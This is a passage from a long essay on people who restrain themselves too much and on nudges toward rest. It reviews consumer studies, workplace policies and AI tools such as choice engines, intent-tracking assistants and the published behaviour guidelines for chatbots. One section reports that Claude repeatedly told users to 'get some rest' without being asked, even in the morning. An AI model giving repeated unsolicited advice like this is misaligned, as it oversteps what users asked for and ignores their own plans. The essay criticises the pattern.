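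When the evidence stays mixed, an assistant can still ask a question or suggest a trial, and accept the answer. Repeated prompts are much harder to justify, because they would make a person who endorses their discipline keep defending it.

### An artist, an athlete and a carer

Three invented people show how these tests work together. A painter spends every weekend in the studio. A runner is training for a marathon that is ten weeks away. An exhausted man looks after his wife, who has dementia.

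| | Painter | Runner | Carer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from own plans | No, she plans to paint | Yes, she runs on scheduled rest days | Yes, he has twice cancelled a weekend of respite care |
| Endorses it when calm | Yes, and knows what it costs her | Endorses the training plan but not the extra runs | Endorses caring for his wife, but says he can't go on like this |
| Makes exceptions | Yes, she stopped when her sister visited | No, she ran with a painful shin | Almost never |
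| Main motive | Wants to finish the pictures | Fears losing her discipline | Loves his wife and feels guilty about leaving her |
| Rest | Enjoys it when she takes it | Restless on days off | Spent his one free day worrying |

The painter's case is fairly easy. She works as many weekends as the lawyer and may earn nothing from them, but she shows little sign of overcontrol. An assistant that counted only her hours would get this wrong. Her friends might wish she came to dinner more often, but that is for them to raise with her, and it doesn't show that she is failing by her own standard.

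The runner's training in the rain and her extra runs need separate judgments. She often dislikes training in the rain, but she has good reasons for it and would be annoyed with an assistant that told her to stay in bed. The extra runs are different, because rest days are part of the plan she chose, and running with a painful shin could ruin her race. The plan and the rest serve the same goal, so she isn't choosing between discipline and pleasure.

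Her motive suggests a personal rule, perhaps "a serious runner runs every day". If so, telling her to relax would probably fail. She might respond better to an equally clear replacement rule, such as never running on the plan's rest days. An extra run would then count as a lapse, so her fear of lapses would protect her, although the fear would remain.

The carer shows how easily the tests can mislead. He drops his own plans, makes almost no exceptions, feels guilty and can't enjoy a day off, so he looks more overcontrolled than anyone else here. But perhaps he cancelled the respite care because the agency sent a stranger and his wife became frightened. If so, he may have had a good reason both times, and his worry on his day off may have been justified.

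An assistant should therefore ask him what he would need in order to feel able to leave. If he names someone his wife trusts, it would be most useful to help him ask that person to look after her on a regular Saturday. If that person agrees and he still cancels, it becomes more likely that guilt, or a rule that only he can look after her, is stopping him. It would then make sense to ask him about the guilt, but starting with a message about self-care would have treated a shortage of help as a flaw in his character.

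## Nudges that encourage rest and pleasure

Suppose the lawyer looks back at a year of cancelled walks and wants to cancel fewer. Marketing researchers have tested several ways of getting people to accept a treat, mostly recording what people chose or bought. Employers and software firms have tried ways of getting people to rest. Studies of rest have more often recorded how people said they felt, but have seldom singled out people who were restraining themselves too much.

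### Committing to a treat in advance

On Wednesday the lawyer wants to go walking, but on Saturday the lawyer values the office at 10.4 and the walk at 10. A cancellation fee that feels worse than 0.4 would be enough to keep the lawyer to Wednesday's choice. Kivetz and Simonson repeat George Loewenstein's remark that many academics similarly book expensive, non-refundable holidays to make themselves stop working.

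In one real lottery, Kivetz and Simonson offered women at an airport a choice of prizes, either $85 in cash or a massage or facial worth up to $80. They noted on the form that a winner could spend the cash at a spa. When the draw was a week away, 18 percent chose the spa treatment, and when it was fourteen weeks away, 36 percent did. Across fifteen hypothetical choices of this kind, the typical share choosing the luxury was 24 percent.

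Some of these people may have answered carelessly, as some of the gym members who accepted any contract probably did. Kivetz and Simonson checked for this by offering one group $80 in cash or a massage worth $70, and another group $80 in cash or $70 off their grocery bills. A quarter of the first group took the massage, but only 9 percent of the second took the groceries. If about 9 percent of people will accept any poor offer, about 16 percent of the first group had a reason for wanting the massage in particular. Yet when a third group chose directly between the massage and the groceries, 63 percent took the groceries. This makes sense if people expect to spend cash on groceries anyway, and see the massage as a way to prevent that.

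Asking people how they would use a prize also raised the share who committed to the more pleasurable option. Of people choosing between $1,300 and a Caribbean cruise of the same value, 14 percent took the cruise. When Kivetz and Simonson first asked people what they would do with each prize, 24 percent took it. Most expected to spend the cash on things like bills, savings and education. An assistant could easily ask the same question without telling anyone which answer is right.

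None of these experiments measured whether people were better off. One winner, who had chosen a $200 restaurant certificate, later wrote that "the $200 check plain and simple would be GREAT!" Kivetz and Simonson conclude that a commitment has to be binding to work. But the winner may have needed the money by then, in which case a binding commitment would have done harm. A better test would send some winners to the restaurant and give others a cheque, whatever they had chosen, and ask them all a year later whether they were glad to have had it.

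Kivetz and Simonson use the results largely to advise sellers. They suggest that sellers could charge a premium for treats that customers pay for in advance and can't convert back into cash. The premium is worth paying only for someone who would otherwise go without the treat and regret missing it.

Paying early may also help for a reason largely unrelated to β. *Tightwads and Spendthrifts* (Rick, Cryder and Loewenstein, 2008) describes people who spend less than they would ideally like because the thought of paying hurts. They may find a July holiday easier to enjoy if they paid for it in January, because the pain of paying has passed.

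### Asking about regret ten years from now

People tend to expect that tomorrow they will regret having indulged, but that in ten years they will regret having held back. Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, tested whether asking people about their regret in ten years would change what they bought.

Keinan and Kivetz joined 57 university staff and students on a bus to a shopping mall. During the ride, the shoppers imagined choosing between an expensive piece of clothing they loved and a cheaper one that was just as useful. Half said which choice they would regret more tomorrow, and half said which they would regret more in ten years. They then had five hours to shop. On the way back, the researchers surprised them by asking them to list what they had bought.

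Shoppers who had thought about the next day said 26 percent of their purchases were things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 43 percent for those who had thought ten years ahead. Two judges who did not know the hypothesis also rated the ten-year group's purchases as more pleasurable.

Everyone on the bus answered a question about regret, so the mall experiment can't show whether thinking ten years ahead made people spend more freely or thinking about tomorrow made them more careful. In an earlier experiment, Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a choice of lottery prizes, either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to a nightlife guide. With no question about regret, 40 percent chose the guide, compared with 34 percent after a question about tomorrow and 68 percent after one about ten years ahead. Most of the difference between the two questions therefore seems to come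 from the one about ten years ahead.

The Thanksgiving experiment tested whether the effect would last several days. Three days before the holiday weekend, students rated how much they expected to regret things such as not travelling more or not studying more over the weekend. Some imagined looking back after forty years, some after a week, and some at no particular time. After the weekend, 74 of the 94 students reported what they had bought.

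| Looking back after | 40 years | One week | No set time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending | $134 | $93 | $63 |
| Median spending | $100 | $76 | $34 |
| Purchases judged pleasurable | 57% | 31% | 35% |
| Concern with enjoying themselves (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

The difference in spending between the first two groups was not statistically significant, and the one-week group had only twenty students. The change in what students bought is better supported than the change in how much they spent.

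It is much less clear that any of this did the shoppers good. Keinan and Kivetz did not ask whether people still liked their purchases a month later, or whether they could afford them. The last row of the table comes closest to measuring welfare, but it records how much students cared about having a good time, not whether they had one. The experimenters also put the same question to everyone, although buying more things one doesn't need is good for someone who never buys anything nice and bad for someone with credit-card debt.

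Much of this research was written with sellers in mind, which may explain why it counted purchases. Keinan and Kivetz advise luxury brands to prompt thoughts of long-term regret, and suggest, without having tested it, that this will also leave customers more satisfied. *Tapping Into Consumer Regret*, a digest in strategy+business, recommends the finding to marketers of Hawaiian holidays and expensive cars. The article also suggests that people who chronically deprive themselves could ask themselves the question. This is the better use of it, because the lawyer might well care in ten years about a missed walk with friends, but few people will still be thinking about a jumper they didn't buy.

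Another of Keinan and Kivetz's experiments is more promising for symmetric debiasing. Students recalled a time they had chosen work or pleasure, rated their regret, and then picked a reward of either $5 or four Swiss chocolate truffles. Of those who recalled choosing work at least five years earlier, 67 percent took the truffles, compared with 10 percent of those who recalled choosing pleasure the week before and 26 percent of a comparison group that recalled an unrelated choice.

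Remembering their own past choices thus seems to have moved people in either direction. But the experimenters decided which kind of choice each student recalled, and each of these groups had only about twenty students. An assistant would have to let people choose their own examples, because choosing for them would decide the answer in advance.

### Deadlines on enjoyable things

A shorter deadline can make people more likely to use a gift certificate. In *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) gave 64 students certificates for cake, half of them valid for three weeks and half for two months. Ten of the 32 students with the shorter certificate redeemed it, compared with two of the 32 with the longer one, according to Blood Sweat and Ideas (2009). Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time. An earlier group, who only made predictions, had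 expected the longer certificate to get more use and had greatly overestimated the use of both.

CUBIC's *#80 Someday Never Comes* summarises other experiments in the series that found the same pattern. People were less likely to use free cinema tickets that stayed valid for longer, and they put off going even more when they had more tickets. Visitors who spent two weeks in a city also saw more of its sights than people who had lived there for a year. This comparison is weaker evidence, because tourists have time off and have come to see the sights.

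A deadline can help even people who are not hyperopic. Suppose that booking a massage takes a tedious phone call, which counts as −3 on the day it is made, and that the massage will be worth 5 next week. For someone with a β of 0.7, calling today is worth −3 + 0.7 × 5, or 0.5, while calling tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (5 − 3), or 1.4. They will face the same comparison tomorrow, and if they don't foresee this, they may put off the call until the certificate expires. On the last day before a deadline, calling is still worth 0.5 but waiting is worth nothing, so they call.

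Someone with a β of 1.3 would make the call at once, because calling today is worth 3.5 and calling tomorrow only 2.6. They would first have trouble on the day of the massage, if they had work to do. An unused gift certificate is therefore poor evidence that its owner is too strict with themselves. The owner may equally be a little lazy about phone calls, and would then benefit more from being given the phone number than from being encouraged to enjoy life.

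Shu and Gneezy's explanation for the delay is that people expect to have more free time later. Another is that people are waiting for an occasion good enough for the treat. In a 2010 interview with Marketplace, Shu admitted to saving good bottles of wine for this reason, and said that people are more inclined to hold on to a $100 gift certificate than a $25 one. The UCLA Anderson Review describes research by Shu and Marissa Sharif on how waiting can backfire. People leave chocolates until they are no longer appealing, or save a concert pass for a favourite band and end up using it on one they don't care about.

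The longer people have waited, the more special they seem to want the occasion to be. In *Lost time undermines return behavior*, Hagen and O'Brien (2025) asked 200 students to think of a close friend, either one they had been in touch with recently or one they had not contacted for a long time. The students could then write the friend a short note of thanks or do a dull task. Of those thinking of a recent contact, 55 percent wrote the note, compared with 41 percent of the others.

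Hagen and O'Brien also measured happiness straight after the task, which most of this research does not do. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had thought of a recent contact averaged 4.3, and those who had thought of a lapsed friend averaged 3.4. The gap roughly halved when the researchers controlled for which task people had chosen. Avoiding the friend probably explains part of the difference, though thinking about a lapsed friendship may be a little sad in itself.

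They tried to fix this by changing what counts as a special occasion. In April 2021, they recruited 599 Americans who were still waiting to return to something they had missed during the pandemic, such as travel or concerts. Of those who received no help, 64 percent planned to wait for a better opportunity even when a good one was available, compared with 51 percent of those who first wrote about how any occasion can be made special. Writing about how a long gap can feel short made no difference.

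This last experiment measured only intentions, and Hagen and O'Brien are careful about calling the delay a mistake, because waiting may make a reunion better or give people a better story to tell. But when they asked people who had chosen a boring task over texting an old friend, 92 percent said they were waiting for the right time and did not enjoy the wait, so they were not savouring the prospect.

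A drawback of a short deadline is that it takes the treat away from anyone who is ill or busy for those three weeks, and the shop keeps the money if a customer paid for the certificate. Even so, people in the cake experiment were more likely to get their treat with the shorter deadline, because so few used the certificate with the longer one. An assistant could provide much of the benefit without this drawback by suggesting a date and leaving the certificate valid.

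### Presenting pleasure as a long-term gain

These nudges reach everyone, whether or not they restrain themselves too much. Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, tried to identify the people who might need them. They developed a questionnaire to measure aversion to indulgence and found in three studies that scoring high on it is different from having good self-control. This partly fills the gap left by the Brief Self-Control Scale.

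Haws and Poynor then changed how they described a luxury or an indulgent goal. A concrete description of a weekend away might mention the hotel and train times, while an abstract one would mention staying close to family. Thinking abstractly made indulgence more appealing to people with high hyperopia scores, because they could see it as serving a long-term goal. The description fit how they already judged things, so nobody had to persuade them to care less about the future.

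The same change can also make people indulge less. Mehta, Zhu and Meyers-Levy (2014), in *When does a higher construal level increase or decrease indulgence?*, note that most earlier research had found that abstract thinking reduces indulgence. They found that it increases indulgence when people are thinking about themselves and reduces it when they are not. A designer who overlooked this condition could make the lawyer stricter.

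The evidence concerns appeal and doesn't show that people's lives improved. Here too the advice was for sellers. The Illinois News Bureau quotes Mehta recommending that luxury brands get customers to picture themselves in the distant future. A high score indicates that a person is averse to indulgence, but not that they wish they were less averse. A painter who spends every weekend in her studio might score high on frugality and have no complaint.

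The questionnaire has since let researchers test whether deadlines help hyperopic people in particular. Gagné Jarry (2019), in *The Interplay Between Scarcity Appeals and Hyperopia*, reasoned that a limited-time offer would give such people an excuse to indulge, but three studies of the idea had mixed results. There is therefore no firm evidence that deadlines help hyperopic people, although they do get ordinary students to eat cake.

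Justifying pleasure by its results can also spoil it. A lawyer who accepts that walking is good for concentration may start timing the walks and enjoy them less. Keinan and Kivetz argue in *Productivity Orientation and the Consumption of Collectable Experiences* (2011) that people who constantly try to use time productively choose unusual experiences, such as a night in an ice hotel, over ones they expect to enjoy more.

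### Taxing workaholism

*The Economics of Workaholism* (2008), by Daniel Hamermesh and Joel Slemrod, applies the economics of addiction to work. They suggest that work can be habit-forming, so that working a lot now makes it harder to stop later, and that it can harm the worker's family and colleagues. In American survey data, they found that well-educated people with high incomes were more likely to postpone a planned retirement. They concluded that workaholism is a reason for a more progressive income tax than would otherwise be right.

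This works like a sin tax on work. With a β of 1.3, the lawyer feels a later benefit of 8 as 10.4, so a charge of 2.4 on working that Saturday would cancel the exaggeration. The lawyer would then compare 8 for working with 10 for walking, and go walking. But the student already feels a later benefit of 8 as only 5.6. The same charge would reduce that to 3.2, and the student would now give up revision for a pleasure worth 4.

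An income tax is even less precise, because it depends on earnings rather than hours. A surgeon who works a short week for high pay would face the higher rate, while a cleaner with two jobs might not. The tax would not affect the painter, who earns nothing at weekends. A lawyer who works to avoid feeling weak-willed isn't mainly working for the money, so the tax might not persuade them to work less.

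Delayed retirement is also ambiguous evidence. Someone who planned to stop at 62 and is still working at 66 may be unable to let go, or may have discovered that their savings were too small, their health was good and they liked their colleagues. Surveys that compare plans with behaviour can't distinguish between these explanations. Hamermesh and Slemrod's argument is theoretical, supported by a suggestive pattern, and no government has tested it experimentally.

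### Time off that nobody has to ask for

People can decline a default holiday, and those with a strict personal rule about work probably will, because they would count the day off as a lapse. If the office is closed, taking the day off isn't evidence about anyone's willpower, so a lawyer who follows such a rule can go walking without trusting herself less.

In *Making Time Off Predictable—and Required* (2009), Leslie Perlow and Jessica Porter describe experiments with required time off at the Boston Consulting Group. In one experiment, each consultant on a team had to take a full day off every week, and in another, each had to take one evening off without checking email. Many resisted at first, and some worried about their careers. After several months, consultants on these teams were more satisfied with their jobs than colleagues on other teams. Team members also met every week to talk about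 how the work was going, so the time off may not fully explain the difference.

European Union law entitles workers to at least four weeks of paid leave a year, which employers can't replace with pay unless the job is ending. In 2018 the Court of Justice ruled that workers do not automatically lose leave they never asked for. The employer must first have encouraged them to take it and warned them that it would lapse. This gives firms a reason to remind the people who are least likely to book a holiday.

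Shorter working weeks have better evidence on wellbeing than any of the consumer nudges. Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries through a six-month trial in which employers cut hours without cutting pay (*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*). Compared with workers at twelve companies that had not made the change, these employees saw their burnout fall and their job satisfaction and mental health improve. The gains were generally largest for people whose hours fell most.

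The companies in the trial volunteered, and the employees rated themselves, knowing that a good result might let them keep the free day. The bigger difficulty is that almost anyone would enjoy working less for the same pay. The trial shows that the shorter week was good for employees on average, but not that they had been working more than they endorsed. The shorter week does address a common reason for refusing rest, the worry about falling behind colleagues, because those colleagues are also at home.

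*I Need a Vacation* (Grant, Buchanan and Shockley, 2025) combined 32 studies and found that wellbeing improved during a holiday and declined afterwards, though more slowly than earlier research had suggested. People who stopped thinking about work benefited more. For a lawyer who answers messages on every walk, a nudge to leave the phone at home may help more than another day's leave.

### Scheduled breaks and rest days

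Short breaks are the easiest kind of rest for software to suggest, and some chatbots already do so. *"Give me a break!"* (Albulescu et al., 2022) combined experiments on breaks of ten minutes or less and found that they made people slightly more energetic and less tired, but did not clearly improve performance overall. An assistant can therefore honestly recommend a break to someone who is tired, but it has less evidence for promising a hard worker that the break will make up for the lost work time.

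Tonietto and Malkoc (2016) found in *The Calendar Mindset* that scheduling a leisure activity for a set time made it feel more like work and reduced people's enjoyment. A rough plan, such as coffee some time in the afternoon, did not have this effect. Rough plans are more pleasant but easier to drop, so an assistant might keep Saturday free of work and let the user decide what to do with it.

Fitness apps have often made rest harder by counting consecutive days of exercise. In 2024, Apple let Apple Watch users pause their daily activity goals without losing their streak, and set lower goals for particular days. This removes a penalty for resting, but a runner who believes that serious runners run every day may still never use the pause.

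Optional days off can even increase effort. Sharif and Shu gave people a small, tedious online job to do over a week, with a goal of working all seven days, five days, or seven days with two emergency days they could skip. The group with emergency days needed to work only five days, the same as the five-day group, but 53 percent of them reached their goal, compared with 26 percent of the five-day group and 21 percent of the seven-day group. Sharif and Shu argue that people are reluctant to use up a reserve.

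That helps someone who keeps giving up, but it makes an allowance of skip days a tool more for persistence than for rest. The runner would probably save hers. An app designed to make her rest would have to include the rest day in the goal, so that her streak continued only if she didn't run that day.

Some training programmes adjust rest to the runner's recovery. In a four-week trial with 26 men, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2007) had one group follow a fixed running schedule. Another group trained hard only when a morning measure of heart-rate variability, a rough sign of recovery, was at its usual level or higher, and otherwise ran gently or rested. The second group's top running speed improved more. The trial was small and measured fitness, not how the men felt about resting. But fitness is close to the right measure for a runner who wants a faster marathon, and if a rest day helps her race,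 she loses nothing she values except the extra run.

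## What AI assistants correct now

A gift certificate with a short deadline pushes everyone who receives it in the same direction. An AI assistant can ask people what they planned and remember the answer, so in principle it could send the student back to revision and the lawyer out for a walk. However, most of the assistants that researchers and companies have described look for distraction, short-sighted spending or too much screen time. Some could correct excessive restraint with little change, but their designers rarely mention it.

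### Choice engines

Sunstein proposed AI "choice engines" in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea in *Brave new world?* (2025). A choice engine is a tool, usually online, that asks people about themselves and what they want, then recommends what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge.

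A car buyer would first describe how they drive and what they care about. The engine would add facts the buyer may neglect, such as the cost of fuel over several years. It would then rank the options as Good, Better and Best, or label one "Best For You". Finally, it might make a poor choice harder. A moderately paternalistic engine might ask "are you sure you want to?" or require extra clicks, and a highly paternalistic one might block the option.

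Sunstein mainly wants these engines to overcome missing information and present bias. His example is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. He cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. Ignoring interest, these buyers should still choose the car in Sunstein's example, because they would value the $8,000 saving at $1,280 or more. But they would value a $2,000 saving at only $320 to $780, so they would mistakenly refuse to pay $800 for it.

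Sunstein accepts that people can be too patient. He writes that "patience has costs, and they might be unreasonably high", and that people need an optimal level of it. But his car, refrigerator and pension examples don't correct excessive restraint. The engines he describes for choosing cars and refrigerators encourage people to pay more now and save later. The pension example is mostly about high fees, poor diversification and plans that don't suit a worker's age, and it doesn't include anyone who saves too much.

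The car engine could still help some people who give the future too much weight. Suppose a buyer with a β of 1.3 is considering an $800 premium that will save only $700 in fuel. The saving feels like $910, so the buyer pays the premium. An engine that showed the true total would recommend the cheaper car. When both sides of a choice are sums of money, an accurate calculation corrects for giving the future too much weight as well as too little. But no database records how much a person loses over ten years by cancelling a walk, so an engine that advised on weekends would have to learn from the lawyer how much past free days were worth.

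Sunstein's strongest argument for personal recommendations comes from warnings that affect the wrong people. Graphic labels on sugary drinks can lead people without self-control problems to drink less, but have a much smaller effect on people with such problems. The average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 not to see the labels. An engine that warned only people who needed it would avoid much of this harm.

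This solves only part of the problem. An engine that tests people only for present bias will classify the lawyer as someone who doesn't need help. An engine that learns from behaviour could make matters worse, since a year of worked Saturdays looks like a strong preference for work. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of Sunstein's later paper "Liberal AI", describes the hope that such engines will identify people's biases, and predict what they will want next year, better than they can themselves. But an accurate prediction that the lawyer will work next Saturday doesn't show that the lawyer would endorse doing so.

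### Comparing the screen with a plan

Choice engines are mostly a proposal, but researchers have built and tested assistants that start from what a user intends. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Intent Assistant. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to check whether people are using their computers for what they said they would.

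A session begins when the user types an intention, such as "study". The assistant asks up to two questions to make it more specific, such as which subject and which materials. Every two seconds, it then checks the screen, the application name and the web address, and gives a distraction score from 0 (a perfect fit with the intention) to 1 (no fit at all). If the user seems to have drifted, the assistant sends a notification suggesting they go back, which they can dismiss or report as a mistake. It uses these reports to improve its later judgments.

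Comparing a user's activity with their stated intention is more flexible than blocking particular websites. A student may need YouTube for a lecture, and one person Choi and colleagues interviewed had turned off a blocker to study and then got distracted. In a test on about 77 hours of computer activity, the assistant distinguished on-task from off-task behaviour with 88 percent accuracy. The researchers made the off-task examples by pairing a recording of one task with the stated intention for another, and such mismatches may be easier to detect than someone slowly drifting off topic.

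Choi and colleagues then had 22 people try the assistant over three weeks and compared it with a simple reminder and with software that only logged their activity. Participants spent an estimated 10.4 percent of their time off task with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the reminder. A language model made these estimates, so it may have missed some of the same things the assistant misses. Participants' own ratings also favored the assistant, but by less. They felt more absorbed in what they were doing (3.7 against 3.3) and rated their activity as slightly closer to their intentions (4.4 against 4.2). Some found the notifications a burden.

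Choi and colleagues present the tool as a way to reduce distraction and lost productivity, but its basic design does not favor work over rest. If the lawyer typed "watch a film and relax", the assistant would treat opening a work document as the distraction and nudge the lawyer back to the film. The researchers could test this with almost no change to the software by recruiting people who find it hard to stop working and asking them to state an intention to rest.

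The harder problem is getting such people to start a session. A lawyer who goes to the office on Saturday out of guilt will probably type "finish the contract", if they type anything, and the assistant will help them finish it. Because the assistant compares the screen with a task, someone still editing the right document at nine in the evening counts as focused unless their stated intention included a time to stop. To detect that the lawyer had broken a plan made on Wednesday, the assistant would have to store that plan and bring it up on Saturday.

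### Meeting a future self

Other assistants are designed to make the future feel more real. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues let young adults talk to an AI version of themselves, thirty years older. The 192 participants, aged 18 to 28, each described an important decision they had not yet made, such as choosing between law school and medical school. They said which option they were leaning toward, answered questions about their hopes for work, family and money, and provided a photograph and a voice recording. The system aged the face, copied the voice and used a language model to invent a life in which the person had chosen one of the options.

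Some participants met one future self, who had chosen either the first or second option. Others met a future self for each option, and another group also met a third, who had taken a path the system had suggested. A control group imagined the future without an avatar. People who met a single future self moved toward the option it represented. Those who met both moved in both directions, and those who met all three were more likely than the control group to choose something new.

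These avatars could therefore encourage either work or rest. The lawyer could talk to an older self who had become a senior partner, or to one who had kept Saturdays free and still went walking with the same friends. Whoever chooses which self appears will influence the lawyer's decision. Earlier researchers mostly used the method to encourage patience. In studies that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, people who saw aged versions of themselves resisted instant gratification more and saved more for retirement.

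Keinan and Kivetz also ask people to look back from the future, with their question about regret in ten years, but people answer it themselves, whereas an avatar gives them an answer generated by a language model. Any regret it expresses about the missed walks is part of the model's story, and nobody has lived it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the avatars simulations, not prophecies, and warn that the model can make up details, but a person may still find it hard to discount a warning in their own voice.

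Showing both futures is fairer, but it doesn't guarantee balance. People who found the conversation more persuasive were more likely to change their minds, so a better-written partner could sway them more than a dull walker. The researchers measured which way people leaned after the conversation, but couldn't know which decision would turn out better. Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily an improvement, especially if they had already thought carefully about the choice.

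### Imagining good things to come

In *AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking*, Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot aimed more clearly at reducing impatience. Episodic future thinking means vividly imagining an event in one's own future. Clinicians use it to make people discount later rewards less steeply, and the researchers cite studies in which short sessions led people to buy and eat less high-calorie food.

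The EFTeacher chatbot guides a person through imagining future events. Each event must be something they look forward to and must fit within a single day. The chatbot asks where they are, who is with them, what is happening and how they feel, then turns the answers into a few sentences in the present tense. It repeats this for dates from one month to ten years away. In the clinical method, people recall these descriptions when they choose between an immediate reward and a later one.

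Twenty-five adults with obesity completed the study. They rated how easy the chatbot was to use and how vivid, important and exciting they found the events, and described the experience in their own words. The study was designed to learn whether people could use such a chatbot, so it gives no evidence that this one changed what they ate.

Suppose the exercise works and adds 0.1 to a person's β. This helps the student, whose β rises to 0.8. The later benefit of 8 now feels like 6.4, so the student revises instead of taking a pleasure worth 6. But the same exercise makes the lawyer stricter by raising their β from 1.3 to 1.4. The benefit now feels like 11.2 to the lawyer, who will refuse any pleasure worth less than that, including one worth 10.5 that they would have taken before.

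The effect might depend on what people imagine. If the lawyer pictures a birthday in ten years with friends who are still close, the walk has a later benefit too. This could make going to the office less attractive without asking the lawyer to care less about the future. Haws and Poynor's abstract descriptions of luxuries worked in a similar way. But a designer would have to choose such scenes deliberately, because someone who has put work first for years might well picture a promotion.

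### The instructions behind Claude and ChatGPT

Many more people use general-purpose chatbots than any of these research tools. Chatbot developers publish long documents about how they want their models to behave, and Anthropic uses one to train its chatbot Claude. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, asks Claude to consider things such as a person's immediate request, the goal behind it, their right to run their own life, and their wellbeing.

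Under the January 2026 text, Claude should give "appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user", not just to their immediate interests. In its example, a user says their boss will fire them if they don't fix some code, and Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to show this concern "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

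The text warns about technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. This wording covers overwork as well as impulse, although the contrast at first seems to favor patience and the text's example is media built to hold attention. An immediate interest can be whatever the person wants from the conversation. When the lawyer asks for help with a contract on Saturday afternoon, the immediate interest is work, and long-term flourishing may require friends and sleep. The example of the stressed coder stops short of addressing overwork, since that person may simply have an unreasonable boss.

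The passage on dependence contains a more useful test, which is whether people "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. Someone who just wants working code, for example, doesn't need a lesson in programming. The test is close to Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" and treats impatience and excessive restraint alike. Askell and Carlsmith apply it to relying on Claude, but it could also be applied to a lawyer's schedule. It would not detect a strict rule that the lawyer sincerely endorses.

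The constitution also discourages Claude from pressing the point. Its examples of excessive caution include lecturing people who haven't asked for guidance and being condescending about their ability to make decisions. This protects the painter, who happily works every weekend, but a model that follows the text closely will often say nothing to a lawyer who would have welcomed a question. Askell and Carlsmith leave the balance to the model's judgment.

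The October 2025 *Model Spec* from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, aims to maximise users' autonomy and favours instructions that users can easily override, partly to avoid paternalism. It tells the model not to make strong assumptions about people's goals, but allows a few mild ones. Unless there is evidence otherwise, the model should assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and a weak preference for self-actualization, meaning fulfilling their potential.

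These assumptions don't settle whether an assistant should correct impatience or excessive restraint. A person may fulfil their potential by finishing a novel at two in the morning or by finally taking up the piano. The average, reasonable person probably wants most weekends free, which would be a good guess about the lawyer but a bad one about the painter. OpenAI limits the harm from wrong guesses by treating the assumptions as defaults that can't override what a user asks for.

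*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". OpenAI has also added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests. Both measures mainly address overuse of the product. But time with a chatbot that benefits a user on a Tuesday can harm them on a Saturday they had kept free, even if the work is equally good. The assistant would need information about the user's circumstances to tell the two days apart, and OpenAI notes that it "rarely knows the user's full situation".

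### Claude tells people to go to bed

In the spring of 2026, many people noticed that Claude kept telling them to rest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found that hundreds of Reddit users had reported it over several months. Claude told some users simply to "get some rest". Others got the message repeatedly, and one was told to go to sleep "for the THIRD time tonight". Another wrote that Claude often suggested at about 8:30 in the morning that they get some rest and continue "in the morning". Some people found the messages thoughtful, while others were annoyed.

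Anthropic did not immediately answer Fortune's questions, but Sam McAllister, who works there, posted that telling users to go to bed was a "bit of a character tic" that the company hoped to fix in future models. So Anthropic knew about the messages and saw them as a fault, which counts against the popular theory that it added them on purpose to look after users. The Reddit posts don't show how often the messages appeared, because people seldom post about conversations without them.

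The cause is less clear. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude was repeating phrases from its training data, which contains a lot about people needing sleep at night. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, guessed that the cause might be a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer gives the model before the conversation starts. He also guessed that the model might start to wrap up when a conversation nearly fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Some users suspected that Anthropic was trying to save computing power, which Quiroz-Gutierrez thought unlikely.

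Some of these guesses are fairly easy to check. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, so readers can look for an instruction about rest. If a full context window were the cause, the messages should become more common as conversations get longer, whatever the time of day. Training could also have produced the habit. Anthropic rewards Claude for replies that fit people's preferences and the company's idea of Claude's character, and a kind remark about sleep might score well. This is also a guess, and Derikiants said a definite answer would need more research by Anthropic.

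Whatever the cause, the messages were poor advice because they did not depend on the facts that make rest a good idea, starting with the time of day. "Get some rest" is silly at 8:30 in the morning for someone who has just sat down at their desk, but sensible for a nurse coming off a night shift. Giving the assistant a clock would prevent the worst mistakes, but wouldn't let it distinguish the nurse from the office worker.

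To tell whether a suggestion to go to bed would help, the assistant would need to know the user's plans. Suppose two lawyers are drafting at eleven on a Friday night. One had promised to stop at seven. The other is working late to keep Saturday free, and going to bed now would mean finishing the draft on Saturday morning. The suggestion would help the first lawyer keep a plan but push the second into breaking one.

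The messages also came without permission. A person who asks on Wednesday for a reminder to stop at ten on Friday has consented to it and chosen its purpose. The reminder can then refer to the person's own reason, such as an early start for a walk the next morning. Without such a request, the message is unsolicited advice about bedtime, and by the third time it is close to nagging.

### Break reminders in ChatGPT

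ChatGPT has a more deliberate feature that reminds users to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI says the reminders are meant to keep time spent with the product "intentional and balanced". Software can reliably measure the length of a session, so the reminders avoid Claude's mistake about the time of day. They are intended for people who stay longer than they meant to, as they might with a social-media feed.

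This makes them closer to a tool against present bias than to one against overwork, although both might use the same words. Suppose three people have each spent three hours with a chatbot, and all of them see a message suggesting a break.

| User | Plan for the day | What stopping would do |
|---|---|---|
| Student chatting about films | Revise | Free time for the revision |
| Lawyer drafting a contract | Go walking with friends | Free time for the walk |
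| Novelist checking a chapter | Write until evening | Interrupt work the novelist endorses |

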